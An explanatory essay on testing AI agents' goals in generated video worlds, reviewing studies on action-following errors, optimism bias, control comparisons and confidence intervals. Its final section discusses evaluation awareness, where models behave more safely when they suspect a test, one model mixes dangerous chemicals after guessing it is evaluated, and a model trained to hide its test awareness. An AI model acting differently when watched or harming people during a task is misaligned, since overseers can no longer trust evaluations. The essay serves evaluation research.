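A generated world can match the prompt exactly at the start and still mislead a tester once the agent begins to act. The agent chooses each move based on the latest images, and the generator uses that move to produce the next images, so an error by the agent or the generator affects both.

*Dual Exam* (2026) describes a run in which the language model GPT-5.6 Sol had to pack a passport, medicine and a charger into a blue backpack and carry it to the entryway. A video model, Seedance 2.5, drew the result of each command. Partway through, a smaller blue pouch replaced the backpack, and the agent continued without correcting the change. The same pair attempted 150 tasks and completed none. That result can't show whether the agent chose badly or the video model drew the wrong consequences, so the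 researchers tested agents in environments with fixed responses, and video models with fixed sequences of actions.

A tester who wants to identify an agent's goal has the same problem. If a run ends at the bakery, the agent may have been seeking the red door, or the generator may have shown a walk that didn't match the agent's actions.

### Videos that don't follow the actions

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely action-conditioned video models follow a robot's commands. Its test, WorldEcho, uses 1,750 action sequences. The researchers ran each sequence in RoboTwin, a programmed simulator of two-armed robots, and gave the video models the same starting images and actions. They compared the grippers' paths in the videos with those in the simulator.

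Some action sequences came from expert demonstrations. Others were slightly altered demonstrations, expert actions replayed from a different starting position, actions chosen by learned policies, or samples from the whole range of feasible movements. Six video models trained only on expert demonstrations all did worse on these other sequences. Their average path error, which combines position and rotation, rose by the equivalent of 1 to 3.5 centimetres. The share of videos with serious visual faults, such as a broken or missing arm, rose by 3.5 to 7.2 percentage points. WorldEcho's main score, which counts each faulty video as a 30-centimetre error, worsened by 2.2 to 4.8 centimetres.

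With an average error of a few centimetres, a tester wouldn't usually mistake a reach for a brush for a reach for a banana on the other side of the table, but single videos can be much further off. In one example the researchers selected, the video model Cosmos3 showed the grippers moving towards a shoe box, while the same commands kept them to its sides in the simulator. A tester watching the video would have wrongly recorded that the robot approached the box.

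Small errors matter more once the gripper reaches an object. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) points out that a slight change in a gripper's approach can decide whether it grasps a cube, misses it or pushes it away, and that video models often ignore such changes. The researchers added known random disturbances to a robot's actions and trained video models to reproduce the effects. For one model, this raised the correlation between predicted and real success rates from 0.47 to 0.79. Training on a wider range of actions also reduced the errors of all six models in WorldEcho, so narrow training data seems to be part of the problem.

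A generated video can also change the apparent reason for a failure. In an example from Zhang and colleagues' *WorldFailBench*, a robot grasped a cloth and dropped it, but the generated video showed it trying to grasp the basket. A tester would take this as evidence of a proxy goal, although the real mistake was clumsiness. The researchers counted how often policies failed by choosing a wrong target, step or order, and how often they failed while carrying out the right step. Across seven video models, the predicted frequencies of these two types of failure were wrong by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points in RoboTwin.

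### Videos that turn failure into success

Robot training data consists mostly of successful demonstrations, so a video model may learn that attempts usually succeed. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call the resulting tendency to show success after actions that should fail *optimism bias*. They took successful sequences of actions and altered them so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip, releasing the object early or overshooting it. The starting scene stayed the same. They report

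failure preservation = 1 − P(video shows success, given actions that should fail).

Failure preservation ranged from 13% to 87% across 12 model configurations and was below 50% for nine of them. Testing a robot policy requires a model that takes the robot's raw movement commands, and the six configurations that do scored between 13% and 49%. The scores came from automatic judges, which agreed with people on more than 85% of the examples used to check them.

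A video model that is better at showing normal tasks can be worse at showing failures. Further training on mostly successful demonstrations raised one model's task completion under normal actions from 14% to 92% but lowered the share of failures it preserved from 49% to 23%. A larger version of the original model preserved only 13% of failures.

Yang and colleagues explain the bias as a product of two influences:

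p(video | scene, actions) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, actions).

The first term reflects what usually happens in such a scene, and the second reflects what these actions imply. If the scene favours success by 19 to 1 and the actions favour failure by 5 to 1, the product still favours success by 19 / 5 = 3.8 to 1. About 79% of the videos would then show a success that the actions should have prevented.

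A generated video can show a robot arm's movement correctly but get the object's movement wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTrue*, altered robot actions in 160 test cases and asked people to look for implausible interactions, such as an object that rises with a gripper that missed it. The reviewers found such faults in 48% of the videos, and in 6% after the model had further training that penalised visible faults. The score for following the commanded path hardly changed, from 0.874 to 0.883, so the model was already generating the arm's movement well before the extra training, and the problem was how it generated contact with objects.

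### What a repair gains and costs

In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce optimism bias in existing models. Their method, CureWM, takes a successful demonstration and alters the actions from some point onwards. It runs the altered sequence in a programmed simulator or on a real robot to see whether it still succeeds, then trains the model further on both the failures and the successes.

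The researchers tested one repaired model on LIBERO-Goal, a group of LIBERO tasks, using 484 altered sequences that failed and 1,196 that still succeeded. The model predicts images and also gives each sequence a value, and they counted a value above 0.5 as a prediction of success. They compared it with the same model trained for just as long on the original data.

| Measure | Original data only | With CureWM |
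|---|---|---|
| Failing sequences predicted to succeed | 80% | 30% |
| Successful sequences predicted to fail (false alarms) | 31% | 38% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.74 |

*AUROC* is the probability that a randomly chosen successful sequence gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failing one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The increase to 0.74 shows that the repaired model had partly learned to tell success from failure. But it had also become more pessimistic overall, which is why false alarms increased.

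With this mixture of sequences, only about 21% of the unrepaired model's predictions of failure were correct. The repair raised this to 43%, so most of the sequences predicted to fail actually succeeded. The drop in optimism also varied across four training runs, which produced models that predicted success for 30% to 43% of failing sequences. The table shows the best of the four.

Low optimism alone can be misleading. On LIBERO-10, a group of longer tasks, the repaired model predicted success for only 2.5% of failing sequences, but it also predicted failure for 99.4% of successful ones.

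Xu and colleagues then repaired a model that predicts video of a real robot arm moving a cup. In two evaluations, they ran 30 failing sequences on the arm and checked whether the model's last predicted image was closer to a recorded success or a recorded failure. When the model was trained only on successful demonstrations, the image was closer to a success for 27 of the 30 sequences. CureWM reduced this to 10 and raised AUROC from 0.67 to 0.90.

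Three people who didn't know which model had made each video also judged the first 15 sequences. By majority vote, none of CureWM's videos showed success, compared with 8 from a model that had only been adapted to the scene. The image comparison had counted 6 of CureWM's videos and 13 of the other model's as successes, so it overstated how optimistic both sets of videos were. The evidence covers one robot and two objects, and repairing the cup task didn't clearly help with picking up a cube.

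The remaining errors have opposite effects on a goal test. An optimistic model may show the brush reaching the bowl after an attempt that actually failed, while a pessimistic one may make the agent look incapable by showing a competent arm failing to pick up the brush.

### Why a proxy leads into unfamiliar territory

*AnyGoal* found that learned simulators have difficulty with behaviour that serves a new goal. An agent pursuing a proxy shows such behaviour when it moves past the requested brush and reaches for the banana, which good demonstrators rarely do. WorldEcho's results also suggest that a video model's errors will be larger for such behaviour.

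These errors could hide a proxy, for example if an arm is heading for the banana and the video model bends its path back towards the brush. They could also make the policy appear to follow a proxy it hasn't learned, if the model shows the arm taking the banana only because arms in its training videos usually did. This false proxy is especially likely to mislead a tester when the policy and the video model learned from the same recordings, because the video then shows the same habit that the tester suspects in the policy.

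*WMPO* (2025) reduces the mismatch by further training its video model on the policy's own attempts, which include situations and failures missing from the demonstrations. The choice of recordings also matters. Xu and colleagues compared 140 of a policy's own failures with 140 failures made by altering successful demonstrations. After training on the altered demonstrations, the values of successful and failing actions differed by an average of 0.124, compared with 0.014 after training on the policy's own failures. The altered sequences start exactly like successful ones, which may help the model learn what the change in action does, though the two sets of failures also differed in other ways. For a goal test, similar recordings would show the arm reaching for the brush and for the banana from the same starting position.

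### Worlds too strange to act in

A generated world may follow the agent's actions but look so odd that the agent can no longer act competently. Objects can change shape or color, and *WMPO* warns that accumulated errors can severely degrade long videos. The 12 configurations in MiraBench scored between 10 and 92 on its 100-point scale for whether an object stays the same throughout a video.

An agent in such a world may wander, as Shah and colleagues' sphere-following agent did when its view was upside down. This would be a capability failure caused by the simulation, and the tester would learn nothing from it about how the agent acts in a normal town.

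### Comparing test worlds with controls

A control world shows how the agent behaves when the generator's faults are present but the goal and the proxy are together. If the agent gets lost there too, getting lost in the test world isn't evidence about its goal. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) used a similar control to test language models that operate a simulated robot arm. It paired each hazardous task with a harmless one that had the same scene and instruction. In 37% of the harmless tasks that the models left incomplete, a movement command had failed first, partly because of the simulator and the arm's limited reach. Without the harmless tasks, researchers could easily mistake such failures for caution.

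Moving the proxy also makes the scene unusual, so a test world differs from its control in two ways. The tester therefore needs a second comparison, in which they move an irrelevant object, such as a bench, and leave the red door on the post office. The bench should be about as visible as the door, so that the two changes disturb the picture equally.

In this invented example, agents A and B each have 50 runs in each kind of town:

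| Agent | Town | Post office | Bakery | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Control | 40 | 2 | 8 |
| A | Red door on the bakery | 12 | 30 | 8 |
| A | Only the bench moved | 39 | 3 | 8 |
| B | Control | 40 | 2 | 8 |
| B | Red door on the bakery | 12 | 3 | 35 |
| B | Only the bench moved | 14 | 2 | 34 |

Moving the door cuts both agents' success from 80% to 24%, so success rates alone don't distinguish them. A's visits to the bakery rise from 4% to 60%, so A is probably seeking the red door. B's visits rise only from 4% to 6%, and B gets lost just as often when only the bench moves. Either the generator or B handles changed scenes badly, and the test doesn't reveal B's goal.

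The standard error of A's 56-point increase is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 50 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 50) = 0.075,

which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 41 to 71 points. This assumes 50 separately generated towns of each kind. If the tester generates 10 towns and runs the agent five times in each, a town with a badly drawn post office spoils five runs at once. When *m* runs share a town and the correlation between their results is ρ, *n* runs are worth only

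*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the 50 runs are worth about 17, and the interval widens to 31 to 81 points. It is therefore better to generate more towns than to repeat runs in the same one.

Similar behaviour in the two kinds of town is weaker evidence than a clear difference. Zhang and colleagues changed the position, orientation or size of objects by amounts that sharply reduced a policy's success in a programmed simulator. In RoboTwin, 95% of the video models' responses understated the change in success. The study measured success rather than destinations, but a generator that understates the effects of moving an object could also hide an agent's pursuit of a proxy.

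### Testing the simulation without the agent

The tester can check the generator by replacing the agent with a script. One script sends the arm to the brush and another sends it to the banana, and the tester records which object the video shows the arm approaching. If the video shows the arm approaching the banana in 20% of the runs scripted to reach the brush, then seeing a policy reach for the banana in 25% of its runs is little evidence that it is pursuing a proxy goal. In a generated town, a person can walk to each building and check that its door keeps its colour and that the route stays open.

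Repeating a generation can also help show whether the agent or the simulation is at fault. The tester saves the commands from one suspicious run and uses them to generate the video ten more times from the same starting image. The agent makes no new choices, so any difference between the videos comes from the generator. If the arm reaches the banana in all ten, the commands probably lead there, although a consistent bias in the video model could produce the same result. For a robot arm, the tester can rule out such a bias by calculating the path directly from the commands. Chen and colleagues compared the calculated path with the one in the video when they selected generated videos for training.

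This calculation shows where the commands lead, but the policy chose them in response to generated images. If the video model moved the banana to the brush's place halfway through the run, even a policy that seeks the brush might end up at the banana. The tester still has to check that both objects stayed in place.

The tester should also score each run by the first object the arm approaches, not by success, to avoid most errors in how the simulation handles contact. A tester could adapt Jeon and Ye's scale, which gives 5 for success, 4 for near success, 3 if the object falls apart or changes beyond recognition after the robot touches it, 2 for an approach without contact and 0 for irrelevant behaviour. In a goal test, each candidate object would get its own score, and a banana that dissolved on contact would still count as the arm's target. People should check some of the scores, since Jeon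 and Ye found cases in which an automatic judge reported success or near success although the scene had hardly changed.

The last control is to repeat a sample of the runs outside the generator. This means copying a robot arm's scene on a real table, as the Veo study did, or programming a town with the same buildings in the same arrangement. The sample should include runs in which the agent seemed to pursue the intended goal as well as suspicious ones, because the generator's errors can hide a proxy goal as well as make one appear where there is none. If the agent chooses the same destination in 18 of 20 repeated runs, the agreement is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%. That would support a strong pattern like A's, but not a difference of a few percentage points.

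### Could an agent recognise a generated world?

None of the controls inside the generator would detect an agent that recognised generated worlds and behaved better in them, because it would go to the post office in both the control and the test.

A simple robot policy's behaviour can depend on how the images look, even if the policy can't recognise that it is being tested. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) checks whether simple classifiers can identify the viewpoint, lighting and sensor noise from the information that a policy uses to choose its movements. Its proposed method brings the classifiers' accuracy closer to chance, which suggests that these visual conditions are easier to identify from the information ordinary policies use. A policy could therefore respond to the look of generated images,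 though the classifier results don't show that it does.

Language models can also reason about whether they are being tested. Alt found such suspicions in the models' visible reasoning in 6% of the runs in which a model controlled the simulated arm step by step, and in 19% of the runs in which it gave a single answer. The models rarely mentioned that their surroundings were simulated, even though the camera images weren't photorealistic. Early versions of the test presented the hazard immediately and often aroused suspicion, so Alt put one or two ordinary tasks before it.

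All three models whose full reasoning was available behaved more safely when they suspected a test. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. This is only a correlation, and suspicion can also lead to unsafe behaviour. In one run, the same model noted that it was probably in a simulated evaluation, guessed that it was supposed to mix two dangerous chemicals, and mixed them.

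These rates probably miss some cases, because a model can recognise a test without writing this down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model deliberately trained to do this. It also cites earlier work in which test awareness changed behaviour by different amounts, and even in different directions, depending on the model. A tester therefore can't correct for recognition by assuming that every agent behaves a little better when watched.

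More realistic tests seem to make models show fewer signs of knowing they are being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with simulated ones and with traditional, handcrafted tests. On three measures, signs of test awareness in the simulated conversations stayed within 2.6 times the rate in real use, while the rates in the handcrafted tests were substantially higher. These were text conversations, and no published study appears to have measured how often agents recognise worlds from a promptable world generator as tests.

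Such a study would have to separate two kinds of clue that the agent is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes awareness caused by the task from awareness caused by the environment, and investigates the difference by running tasks from real use inside a test environment. In a goal test, the unusual arrangement is a clue from the task, because few towns have a post office with a green door and a bakery with a red one. Flickering textures and drifting objects are clues from the environment. A tester could give the agent ordinary tasks in both real and generated scenes, then repeat the comparison with the unusual arrangement. If the agent acts differently in the generated scenes even during ordinary tasks, their appearance is affecting it. If the difference arises only with the unusual arrangement, the agent may be reacting to the arrangement and the generated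 appearance together, or the generator may be drawing that arrangement badly. The scripted runs can help to tell which.
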